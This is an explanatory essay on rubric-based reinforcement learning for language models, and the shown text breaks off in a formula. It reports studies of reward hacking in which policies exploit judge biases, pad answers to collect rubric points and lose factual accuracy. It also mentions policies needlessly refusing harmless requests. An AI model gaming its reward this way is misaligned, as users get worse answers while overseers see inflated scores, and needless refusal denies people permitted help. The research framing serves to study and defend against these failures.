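An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this difference. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the three stronger models, and GPT-4o-mini was only about four to six points behind, as measured by an F1 score averaged over passes and failures. But those answers came from models that had not trained against either judge, and a small weakness matters much more once a policy has thousands of opportunities to find it. The test result is also a reason not to assume that GPT-OSS-120B is wrong whenever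 it disagrees with the stronger models.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers added a bias to the judge themselves, such as a bonus of 0.5 for answers that praise themselves. In six of eight combinations of bias and dataset, the policy learned to exploit the bias, in one case within 68 steps. A model trained on HealthBench questions reached a score of 47.4 with the normal judge but only 36.1 with the one that rewarded self-praise, below its starting score of 42.8.

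A team can detect a failing judge by having a stronger one grade samples during training, but this is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign. The policy writes some answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. As training teaches the policy to do unprompted what the rubric asks, this gap shrinks. When it stops shrinking, further increases in reward are suspect. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when scores from the stronger judges peaked. However, the measure assumes that following the rubric is the goal, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

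### When the rubric is wrong

To look for faults in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger models compare the original model's answers with those of the model trained on medical questions under GPT-OSS-120B, both with and without the rubric. The three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

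| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular style, made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second.

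A policy trained on these rubrics can earn more reward by saying more, because each additional statement might meet another criterion and there is little penalty if it is wrong or irrelevant. When the policy met more of the criteria that reward content, its answers tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed, so it seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

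The imbalance was partly a human decision. The rubrics came from *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions with rubrics that several language models drafted and merged. Its builders tried including penalties, but the model trained with them scored 63.2 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 without them. They attributed the lower score to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria and left the penalties out. HealthBench, the benchmark behind that decision, itself gives about 76% of its weight to things an answer should contain.

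Even "without the rubric", the stronger models had instructions to rate the five qualities in the table before giving an overall score, to count false claims, and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. These instructions were in effect another rubric, short and general, written by the researchers. The comparison therefore shows that the two standards conflict, but does not by itself prove that the researchers' standard is right. Still, few patients would want a longer answer with more false statements, so the loss of correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

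The disagreement was weaker on HealthBench questions. Physicians' rubrics favoured the trained model in about 68% of the clear comparisons, and the judges without a rubric favoured the original model in about 57%. Overall quality fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Human-written rubrics thus had a milder form of the same weakness. But the policy had trained on drafted rubrics in both cases, so this doesn't show what would have happened if it had trained on the physicians' rubrics. The researchers also trained only one model in each setting, and they present the link between the imbalance and the decline as a correlation.

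### When the sum is wrong

Missing criteria may not explain the whole decline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal and attributes much of it to adding up separate verdicts. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the medical rubrics from RubricHub and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the model's HealthBench score under the rubrics for individual questions. Appropriateness was its score on a separate set of criteria, such as stating an emergency referral clearly, that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training.

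| How the reward combined the same criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of separate verdicts | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all be met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |

One prompt was "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the weighted sum replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that a referral to medical care should not be buried in a long text.

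A weighted sum lets easy points make up for a serious omission. In the cough example, answer B earned 0.5 without giving any warning signs. If the rubric gave its 8 points for signs and causes only to answers that included both, B would earn 0.2 and its advantage would fall from 0 to −0.71. Answer A would still earn 0.8. Training would then discourage B, which it had previously neither encouraged nor discouraged, even though the wording of the criteria would be the same.

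Changing how the criteria were summed recovered a substantial share of the lost appropriateness, between a third and two fifths, but every version still ended well below the untrained model. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered little. Faults in the sum and in the list of criteria probably combine to cause the loss. A better rule for combining criteria can stop the policy from leaving out warning signs to gain credit for causes, but it can't reward asking about smoking if no criterion mentions it.

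The single overall rating did about as well here as the best of the other methods, and it was also Gunjal and colleagues' best method. It may work because the judge can mark down an answer that is bad as a whole. But the judge then sets the weights, so better results come with a standard that nobody can read in full.

### What Rubric Dropout repairs

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make a rubric harder to exploit by changing which criteria count. At each training step, a program removes a new random selection of the criteria, typically 30% to 50%, and calculates the reward from the rest. It uses the same reduced rubric for all answers in a group so that their scores can be compared.

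Leaving out some criteria some of the time is meant to make tricks aimed at a single criterion less reliable. A policy might learn, for example, to begin every answer with a bulleted list because the judge then accepts the answer as "well organised". If that criterion is missing half the time, the trick adds nothing to the reward half the time, while an answer that is better in many respects usually still scores well.

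Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models on questions from other collections. Without dropout, the score Claude gave the largest model on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising to 72%.

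| Largest model, steps 400 to 600 | Without dropout | With 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Medical: Claude's score | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Medical: criteria only GPT-4o-mini accepted | 40.4% | 37.2% |
| Science: Claude's score | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Science: criteria only GPT-4o-mini accepted | 37.3% | 29.5% |

The biggest medical gain was 3.0 points, for the middle-sized model. Dropout mostly slowed the decline in scores and did little to raise the peak. The largest model's best medical score was 31.5% with dropout and 31.2% without it, and its best science scores were 69.8% and 67.5%. A team that used a strong judge to decide when to stop training would therefore gain much less from dropout than the gains in the table. Each result comes from a single training run.

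Repeated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and the program drops each with 50% probability, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

Rubric Dropout addresses failures of the judge. It mainly reduces the credit that a weak judge gives and a stronger judge would refuse. It adds no criteria, so a requirement missing from the whole rubric is also missing from every random half, and the question about smoking would still earn nothing. Dropout may protect some unlisted qualities indirectly, because it slows the policy's drift towards templates. With dropout, for instance, the largest model met 44.0% of the physicians' criteria about taking the context into account, instead of 31.3%. But that protection would be a side effect, and nobody could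 rely on it to supply a particular missing requirement.

### From an omission to a habit

When someone uses a rubric to grade a finished answer, an omission from the rubric may not harm the person who reads the answer. If the rubric leaves out a question about smoking, asking it earns no points, but the patient can still answer it. After training with that rubric as the reward, the model may no longer ask. This also affects patients whose questions were never in the training data, and they see the model's answer without the rubric.

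In a repeat of the medical experiment from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 training steps, or about 3,200 questions at 64 per step. A penalty for moving away from the original model preserved that model's good behavior only when the penalty was strong enough to prevent most of the learning as well.

Some qualities survive even when the rubric doesn't list them, because the policy starts with habits from earlier training and keeps many of those that don't get in the way of earning points. Omitting a requirement is therefore most dangerous when it competes with the listed ones. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, safety ratings hardly changed, but conciseness collapsed because nearly every criterion rewarded adding something. In the experiments with rubric rewards for writing, appropriateness even improved by 16 points,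 for reasons the researchers could not fully explain.

A rubric used for training therefore gives its author more power than one used only for grading, including power the author may not have meant to use. If a drafting model lists thirty things to mention and an editor finds each of them reasonable, the rubric can teach a policy to be long-winded, although neither wrote that down as a goal. The mistake is also harder to correct in training. A teacher can add a criterion and grade the essays again, but Mahmoud and colleagues would have had to repeat a training run that occupied 16 high-end processors for about a day and a half, and larger models need far more computation.

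The people who run the training can still catch such a habit if they keep some of their own criteria out of the reward. The coverage score did not show the decline in the medical answers, which appeared only under criteria that physicians had written and the policy had never trained on. Such criteria have to come from someone who did not simply approve the draft, or they are likely to have the same gaps.

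## Rubrics that models rewrite during training

Criteria kept out of the reward can expose a model's bad habit, but training will keep rewarding the habit until someone changes the rubric. Several research teams now have a language model revise the rubric as the policy changes. Their designs differ in how much of the standard people still control.

### Why a fixed rubric stops teaching

A policy learns from a question only if its answers get different scores. Suppose it has learned to meet all three criteria in the cough rubric and writes eight answers that each score 1.0. Every advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing, even if one answer recommends leftover antibiotics, which the rubric has no rule against.

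Now suppose one of the eight answers uses jargon, loses the 2 points for plain language and scores 0.8. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is very small here, so this answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. On this question, the policy then learns only from this minor fault. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, add that a rubric can also be too strict early in training, when nearly every answer fails the same criteria.

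*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a policy that had outgrown its rubric. The task was to explain in exactly three bullet points, each under eight words, why public-key cryptography matters. The policy had nearly mastered the format, but its points ("Secures messages online", "Protects important information" and "Helps keep systems safe") all made the same vague claim. A model then cut the weight of the format criterion from 1.00 to 0.25 and added criteria for naming concrete functions and fitting in more information. A later answer named key exchange, website authentication and digital signatures.

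Policies also develop faults that the first rubric did not cover. In three of Wu and colleagues' training runs, 334 of the 1,200 revisions mainly addressed such faults. The most common were padding (23%), superficial formatting (21%) and refusing harmless requests (19%).

### Training a rubric writer alongside the policy

EvoRubrics trains a policy and a rubric generator together. Both start from the same small open model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, and each has its own added weights. At every step, the policy writes several answers to a medical question, and the generator writes several rubrics for that question. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer under every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics, and each rubric gets its own reward. The program then updates both models.

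The generator's reward gives equal weight to four measures.

| Measure | What earns a high reward | Human input |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The rubric gives the policy's answers widely different scores | None |
| Diversity | The criteria differ from one another in meaning | None |
| Alignment | The judge finds the rubric similar to the physicians' rubric | Physicians' rubric |
| Constructiveness | Answers revised with the rubric's help score higher under the physicians' rubric | Physicians' rubric |

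The first two measures don't depend on quality. Discrimination is the standard deviation of the scores. If a rubric gives three answers 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, its discrimination is about 0.24. A rubric that gave the same answers 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 would have the same discrimination. The generator can learn which ranking is right only from the physicians' rubrics, which come from HealthBench.

Ding and colleagues also tested a version without the physicians' rubrics or the alignment measure. It rewards the generator when revised answers score higher under the generator's own rubric. A generator could earn that reward by including a criterion for something easy to add, such as a closing summary, whether or not the patient needs one.

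The table shows results for the smaller model. The first two columns give the share of available points the model earned on medical questions, and the third gives the share of instructions in FollowBench, a general test, for which it met every constraint.

| Training | HealthBench, hard questions | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
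| Physicians' rubrics, unchanged | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics with physicians' rubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without them | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

The version without human rubrics gained almost as much on HealthBench, the collection it had trained on, but declined on the other two tests. Physicians' rubrics alone did not prevent a similar decline, so the benefit seems to come from combining them with the generator's. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and testing, so the policy may have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. The researchers also ran each experiment only once.

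Results were much less favourable on *RubricBench*, which tests rubrics against human preferences. The smaller model's rubrics matched those preferences in 48.9% of answer pairs before training and 51.9% after the full EvoRubrics procedure, far below the 84.9% that DeepSeek-V3.2 had reached with human rubrics.

The version without human rubrics also changed which criteria its generator emphasized. Accuracy on the safety pairs rose from 28.8% to 53.8%, while accuracy on instruction-following pairs fell from 54.0% to 45.2%. Ding and colleagues think the medical training data pulled the criteria towards safety. More attention to safety may be welcome, but nobody chose to give up accuracy on instruction following for it.

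### Anchors that the model cannot rewrite

AMARIS uses larger models to revise the rubric but doesn't let them change some criteria. At each step, GPT-OSS-120B scores the policy's answers and writes a diagnosis of each one. GPT-5.1 summarises the diagnoses, searches a record of earlier problems and revisions, and edits the rubric. It can create, reword, delete, reweight, merge or split criteria.

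Wu and colleagues analysed three runs containing 3,480 edits, or about 1,160 per run. A run with one shared rubric took about 80 hours, so GPT-5.1 made an edit roughly every four minutes. A person could inspect the record afterwards, but could hardly review each edit before it took effect.

The instructions to GPT-5.1 describe an "anchor" set of criteria that it must not change, meant to stop the policy from drifting too far. In a chemistry example the anchor requires a correct final answer, and in a medical example it forbids harmful advice. Wu and colleagues do not say who writes the anchors. When all questions share one rubric, a model writes the first version after seeing the policy's first answers. When each question has its own rubric, the first version comes from the training dataset, and language models drafted the science and medical rubrics in those datasets. An anchor could therefore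 be a criterion that one model wrote and later models cannot change.

An anchor also keeps a criterion in the rubric without setting how much it affects the score. In the chemistry example, the policy gave the right equation but repeated it under several headings. GPT-5.1 merged three formatting criteria into one, worth 3.5 points, for a single complete final answer. Clean formatting was worth another 1.2, and the anchor for a correct equation was worth 1. Taken literally, the new rubric gives a wrong equation in one neat block at least 3.5 points and a correct equation stated twice at most 2.2. To protect correctness, the rubric's author would also have to reserve a share of the points for the anchor or require an answer to meet it before earning any others.

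The rest of the rubric changed during training. Between the first and last fifths of a run, the average number of safety criteria fell from 4.0 to 2.2 and the number of correctness criteria from about 6 to 4, while the number for optional extras, such as giving examples, rose from about 1 to 6.6. This shift makes sense if the policy has mastered the basics, but it also makes the reward less able to correct later lapses in them.

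Some edits involve professional judgment. A user who had missed a dose of amoxicillin, an antibiotic, asked whether to double the next one, and the policy refused to advise. GPT-5.1 relaxed the rule against dosing advice to allow common low-risk guidance, such as not doubling a dose, and added a penalty for needless refusals. It had found a record showing that an earlier, broader penalty had made answers to risky dosing questions too direct. Many pharmacists would probably approve of the narrower rule, but in this system GPT-5.1 decides which guidance counts as low-risk.

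With a shared rubric, AMARIS raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, from 35.0% to 41.1%. A further comparison suggests most of the benefit came from the revised criteria themselves and little from changing them during training.

| Shared rubric used in training | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| First version, never changed | 38.9 | 33.7 |
| Revised at each step without the record | 39.1 | 33.9 |
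| Final version from an AMARIS run, fixed from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 |
| Revised at each step with the record | 41.2 | 35.5 |

The last two rows differ by no more than 0.3 points, well within the variation between repeated tests of the same model. A team could therefore let AMARIS revise a rubric in a trial run, have experts edit the final list of about 23 criteria, and train a new model with the edited list. This would require two training runs, but people could read the standard before the team used it to train the model they meant to use.

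*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) restricts revisions more tightly. Its system may clarify a criterion only if the change preserves the meaning of the initial rubric. For example, it can change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", so that an answer no longer gets credit for remarking that guidelines vary by region. It can also give more weight to criteria the policy often fails, but it can't make an optional criterion outweigh a comparable essential one. These limits preserve the original author's priorities and omissions.

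### Experts who sort the disagreements

*APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives people the largest role. Practising physicians wrote a framework of 50 criteria for medical answers, and doctoral students wrote one of 103 criteria for mathematics. Each framework stays fixed during a training run, and experts approve any changes between runs.

Models still write the rubric for each question. One model selects and weights the relevant criteria, and others turn them into specific yes-or-no tests, check them for faults and rewrite them. On 5,000 mathematics questions, the rewriting changed 93% of the draft rubrics and reduced the average number of criteria from 4.8 to 4.1. Google's developers had similarly cut criteria by hand.

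The framework can supply requirements that drafting models tend to miss. For example, the physicians' criteria include asking follow-up questions, which the dietitians in Szymanski and colleagues' study wanted but the models never mentioned. Given that criterion, a model drafting the cough rubric might include a question about smoking if it judged the criterion relevant to this patient.

Experts then examine samples of questions, answers, rubrics and verdicts. They first check whether each criterion applies to the answer and is a sound requirement. If it fails either test, they correct the criterion and leave the score alone. Otherwise, they score the answer themselves and compare their verdict with the judge's. Invented examples based on the cough question show the possible outcomes.

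| What the expert finds | Example | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Policy error | The answer omits the warning signs, and the judge fails it | Confirms the verdict |
| Judge error | The answer warns about coughing up blood, but the judge finds no warning signs | Corrects the verdict, which can then help to calibrate the judge |
| Error in this question's rubric | A criterion demands a chest X-ray for every patient with a cough | Rewrites or removes the criterion, or changes its weight |
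| Error in the framework | The definition of warning signs leaves out slow ones, such as weight loss | Proposes a new definition for the next run |

The same low score can thus need opposite fixes. If a team treated failures on the X-ray criterion as policy errors, it would train the model to recommend X-rays to everyone.

APTER also labels each question's criteria with the part of the framework they come from, so a program can count failures across questions. When the policy keeps failing one of the experts' criteria, the program pauses reinforcement learning and trains the policy on better answers. A stronger model writes these examples of good work, although people choose which abilities matter.

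The evidence that the human contribution improves results is weaker than the design suggests. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with different rubrics and tested its mathematics on AIME 2024, a competition, and MATH500, a broader set of problems.

| Rubrics used in training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | HealthBench sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| The datasets' own, without a framework | 33.0 | 89.7 | 47.3 |
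| From the framework, before final rewriting | 36.7 | 86.9 | 48.2 |
| From the framework, after final rewriting | 41.6 | 90.9 | 50.5 |

Before the final rewriting, the framework's rubrics did better than the datasets' own on two of these tests and worse on the third. A model did the rewriting, which accounted for more than half of the total gain on AIME and HealthBench. The datasets' rubrics also differed from the framework's in other ways, and none of the paper's five comparisons measures what the experts' sorting added.

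The full method raised Qwen3-8B's HealthBench score from 44.9 to 60.3, as graded by another Qwen model using the physicians' criteria. On MedQA, a medical exam with an answer key, the same model improved only from 63.9% to 64.0%, although a newer model gained seven points. The HealthBench gain may be real even though MedQA results can't confirm it, because open-ended advice requires more than exam knowledge.

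### Repairing a rubric before training

Other systems look for gaps in the rubric before the policy can exploit them. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent writes an answer that gets full marks but does the task badly. In one example, a rubric checks that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia passes. A second agent has to confirm that the defect is serious before a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewing agent confirms that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs up to seven times.

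Yang and colleagues tested the repaired rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair already marked as better. The rubrics picked that answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired drafts and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy rose about 13 points on JudgeBench's reasoning and mathematics sets, but only about 4 on ordinary conversation. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

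*Rubricon* looks for omissions more directly. A model writes an answer intended to satisfy every criterion in the current rubric. A reviewer model then lists what a good answer would still need. The reviewer sees only the task and this answer, so the rubric's wording can't anchor its judgment. Another model turns the omissions that are relevant and not already covered into new criteria.

A later stage can undo some of this work. Rubricon compares how often answers from a stronger and a weaker model meet each criterion, and deletes the criterion if the stronger model's rate is more than 10 percentage points lower. Suppose none of five answers from the stronger model asks about smoking, but one of three from the weaker model does. The stronger model's rate is about 33 percentage points lower, so Rubricon would delete the smoking criterion.

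In both systems, language models determine what is missing. In RubricArmor, the same model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, attacks the rubric, confirms the defect, repairs the rubric and reviews the repair. If that model doesn't treat smoking as important, it is unlikely to attack a rubric for leaving it out, or to confirm the defect if it does attack. A team could instead have a doctor look for defects in the full-mark answer.

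Rubricon's validation is closer to people's own standards. Its rubrics ranked answers from leading models much as expert-written rubrics did, with 9% better agreement than the best alternative method. The researchers also tested the rubrics against human preferences. Training with them led to a HealthBench result 4.5% better than training with the strongest alternative. But a rubric can omit an important requirement and still produce the same ranking as one that includes it, if the tested answers all meet that requirement or all fail it.

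### Why another model's approval is not enough

The designs place the decision about missing requirements in different hands, and their evidence depends on people to different degrees.

| Design | Who decides that a requirement is missing | What the results are checked against |
|---|---|---|
| EvoRubrics | The generator, guided by physicians' rubrics in the main version | Mostly scores from the training judge; also human preferences |
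| AMARIS | GPT-5.1 | Answer keys, automatic checks and model judges |
| MetaRubric | Nobody, since revisions may only clarify or reweight | Medical benchmarks |
| APTER | Experts, with framework changes between runs | Answer keys and a model applying physicians' criteria |
| RubricArmor | One model in several roles | Answer pairs with a known better answer; benchmark scores after training |
| Rubricon | A reviewer model and a model that writes criteria | Expert rubrics, human preferences and HealthBench |

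Wu and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 compare the rubrics without telling it where they came from. It chose AMARIS's final version in 68% of cases, the version revised without the record in 24%, and the initial version in 8%. This is evidence that the revised rubrics were clearer and harder to exploit, at least as judged by GPT-5.4. It can't show that they still expressed what people wanted, because GPT-5.4 may miss the same problems as GPT-5.1.

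The cough example shows how two models can both score a change as an improvement when a doctor would call it a decline. Suppose the doctor would give 5 points for warning signs, 3 for causes, 2 for plain language and 5 for asking about smoking, but the training judge and a second model both score only the first three. Before training, the policy's answer gives the warning signs in plain language and asks about smoking. After training, it also explains the causes but no longer asks about smoking.

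| | Both models' score | Doctor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7/10 = 0.70 | 12/15 = 0.80 |
| After training | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

Adding a third model with the same priorities would make the result look more reliable without making it more accurate. A more capable judge would not help either if it applied the same list.

A model with different priorities might detect the loss, as the stronger judges did in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. This disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but people still have to decide which standard they prefer. Agreement is less informative, since the standard may be sound or the models may all miss the same thing.

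Answer keys avoid this problem only for what they measure. A policy can get more science questions right while becoming less likely to ask a patient for details. HealthBench covers more of what people want, but a model still grades the answers against its criteria.

A direct test would have doctors compare answers from before and after training without seeing the revised rubric. The main experiments on EvoRubrics, AMARIS and APTER did not include such a comparison. The doctors would also need to regrade some earlier answers to check whether their own criteria had drifted.

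## Whether an editor or approver sets the standard

APTER's experts approve every change to a framework they wrote themselves. A teacher using Microsoft Teams approves a generated rubric by saving it, but may not have written any of its criteria. Final approval therefore doesn't show who decided what counts as good work, and there are three common answers to that question.

### Three answers

Ministers rarely write the bills they introduce. Their staff write a draft, and the minister reads it or a summary, perhaps asks for changes, and defends the bill in parliament. People still call it the minister's bill. On this view, a teacher who could have rejected a generated rubric, and who answers to parents for the grades, has set the standard by approving it, whoever chose the words.

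Some scholars who write with AI reason in the same way. GPT-5.6 Pro suggested structures and titles, found literature and wrote parts of early drafts for *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text. The paper still credits only a person as author, because contributing and being an author are different roles, and only the person answers for the errors and the decision to publish. An AI system composed all of *Artificial Organisations* (2026), but the people involved call themselves its authors because they directed the work, decided which ideas deserved attention and take responsibility for the result.

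These are good reasons for saying who should deal with complaints, but a person can be responsible for a decision without having shaped it. A minister may have to answer for a mistake in an office they have never visited. The people behind *Artificial Organisations* guided and corrected the system over about 500 writing projects, which is far more than approving a text. Their example supports an editor's claim to authorship more than an approver's.

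The second answer is that the drafter sets the standard by fixing which options anyone considers. American copyright law treats wording similarly. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the law protects AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements. However often someone revises a prompt, the result reflects "the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation", according to a passage of the report quoted in The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*. The law professor Daniel Gervais gave the Office the example of a shopper who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one, painted by someone else, in a gallery.

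An editor has a better claim to copyright than an approver. The law firm Reed Smith explains that someone who selects and arranges AI material creatively can get protection for the whole, though not for the AI material alone. Mills (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* that the US Supreme Court declined in March 2026 to review a ruling that AI systems cannot hold copyright. So if a teacher accepts a generated rubric unchanged, probably nobody owns the wording.

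But copyright covers expression, not ideas, and a standard consists mostly of ideas. A teacher who dictates every criterion and weight and has a model phrase them has set most of the standard, even though they may own little of the text. Rewriting a model's criteria in better prose may give a teacher ownership of the text, but it doesn't involve deciding anything about good work. The useful part of the legal argument is its distinction between controlling a result and accepting one.

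According to the third answer, authorship is divided. Suppose a generated essay rubric has a criterion for organisation. The model wrote it and the teacher kept it, but the model had learned from rubrics by many other teachers, and its developer had trained it to prefer some kinds of answer to others. A judge may later decide what "well organised" means in a borderline case. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar dispute about books. English common law drew on a Romantic idea of the author as sole originator, and literary theorists objected that this idea ignored outside influences and the reader's part in making meaning.

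Dividing authorship among everyone who influenced a criterion is surely correct as a history of it, but it treats influence and decision as the same thing. According to *Between Puppet and Actor* (2025), philosophers of art have traditionally reserved authorship for someone who can develop and communicate deliberate decisions. The teachers whose old rubrics ended up in the training data made no decision about this class or this essay. Dividing authorship this way can also leave a parent with nobody to complain to. And it doesn't determine how large each share is, which is the interesting question when one person has a veto and a model has written the text.

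### How much a veto is worth

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies this problem in local government. In its model, an official or committee, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback applies, such as last year's budget or no money at all. The law usually fixes this fallback in advance.

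Every voter has an ideal level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that ideal. Voter $i$ accepts a budget $E$ if

$$V_i(E) \ge u_i(q_i)$$

where $V_i(E)$ is what the budget is worth to the voter and $u_i(q_i)$ is what the fall-back is worth. The setter knows all this and proposes the largest budget that at least half the voters will accept.

In an invented school district, the voter in the middle wants to spend $4 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the schools would get nothing when voters rejected the setter's budget, this voter would accept anything up to $8 million. If the law guaranteed the schools $3 million, the limit would drop to $5 million. A worse fallback gives more power to the setter, who can threaten voters with it. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may be better off if the setter can raise some tax without asking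 them.

They also suggested a way to check this. An Oregon school district could raise a certain amount without a vote, calculated from its 1916 finances plus 6% a year. The districts' fall-backs therefore differed for reasons that had little to do with current needs. If the model is right, districts with a low 1916 base should spend more today than otherwise similar districts with a high one.

The model concerns public budgets, so applying it to rubrics is only an illustration. In this illustration, strictness runs from 0, where all work passes, to 10, where almost none does. The approver's ideal is 4, but if they reject the draft, they have to use the department's old rubric, which is at 9. The old rubric is 5 points from their ideal, so they will accept any draft up to 5 points away, which includes every draft from 0 to 9. They will veto only drafts stricter than the old rubric.

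Now suppose the person may edit the draft and can move it to exactly 4, but the work costs them as much as a distance of 3. They will leave a draft alone if it is between 1 and 7 and edit it otherwise. In general, a draft at $x$ stands if

$$|x - a| \le \min(|q - a|,\ k)$$

where $a$ is the person's ideal, $q$ is the fall-back and $k$ is the cost of editing. An approver has no editing option, so only the first term in the bracket applies.

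| What the person can do | Fall-back | Drafts that stand unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 9 | 0 to 9 |
| Approve or reject | 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Edit at a cost of 3 | 9 | 1 to 7 |
| Edit at a cost of 1 | 9 | 3 to 5 |
| Edit at a cost of 6 | 9 | 0 to 9 |

An approver with a decent fall-back has as much control as an editor who can make changes easily, but if editing takes too much effort, an editor has no more control than an approver with a bad fall-back. That effort includes reading and thinking as well as typing. *Fabula* (2026), a study of an AI storytelling tool, reports that one writer said reviewing the generated versions took longer than writing a scene from scratch. Awkward software adds to the effort, as the teachers in the MagicSchool workshop found when they tried to add a criterion.

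This example works even if the drafting model has no preferences. If one generator tends to draft at 2 and another at 6, the same editor, with the same wishes and a cost of 3, will end up with a rubric at 2 or at 6, depending on which software the school bought. Even Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter needn't be cynical, since their example is a school superintendent who sincerely believes that the community needs better schools.

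Anchoring makes the band constrain the drafter less. If the editor's ideal is 4 and the band runs from 1 to 7, the editor should change a draft at 7.5. But if reading the draft pulls the editor's ideal to 5, the band moves to 2 to 8 and the editor leaves the draft alone.

Omissions cause a deeper problem, because the model depends on people seeing all their options and knowing what each is worth to them. Suppose a draft rubric is 5 points from what a teacher wants, mostly because it leaves out the reliability of sources. The teacher notices only the faults in the listed criteria, which amount to 2 points, and leaves the draft alone, though they would have edited it if they had seen the full gap. A single scale of strictness can't properly represent this, since a rubric can be as strict as the teacher wants but apply the wrong criteria.

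Romer and Rosenthal trace the setter's power to "barriers to entry" for rival proposals. An approver could lower those barriers by asking for more drafts. With ten drafts at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, they could choose one within half a point of their ideal. The Copyright Office seems to disagree. It compares repeated prompting to "re-rolling" dice, which gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over the process (quoted in the National Law Review).

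An approver who chooses among ten draft rubrics has considerable control over anything on which the drafts differ, such as strictness, but none over a requirement that all ten leave out. Such shared omissions may be why sampling 32 rubrics instead of 4 did not improve the judges' accuracy in *RubricBench*. A colleague's draft, or even a short list the approver wrote earlier, would probably add more than another ten drafts from the same model.

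### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

A veto also gives less control to someone who doesn't understand what they are reviewing. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For instance, shareholders have the right to control a company's board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often simply approve what their divisions propose.

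In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority depends on who has the better information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but a superior who knows little about the options risks choosing something worse. If the subordinate knows more and wants roughly the same things, the superior does best to accept the proposal, which leaves the subordinate in control without any right to decide.

The superior's expected benefit is

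$$u = EB + (1 - E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

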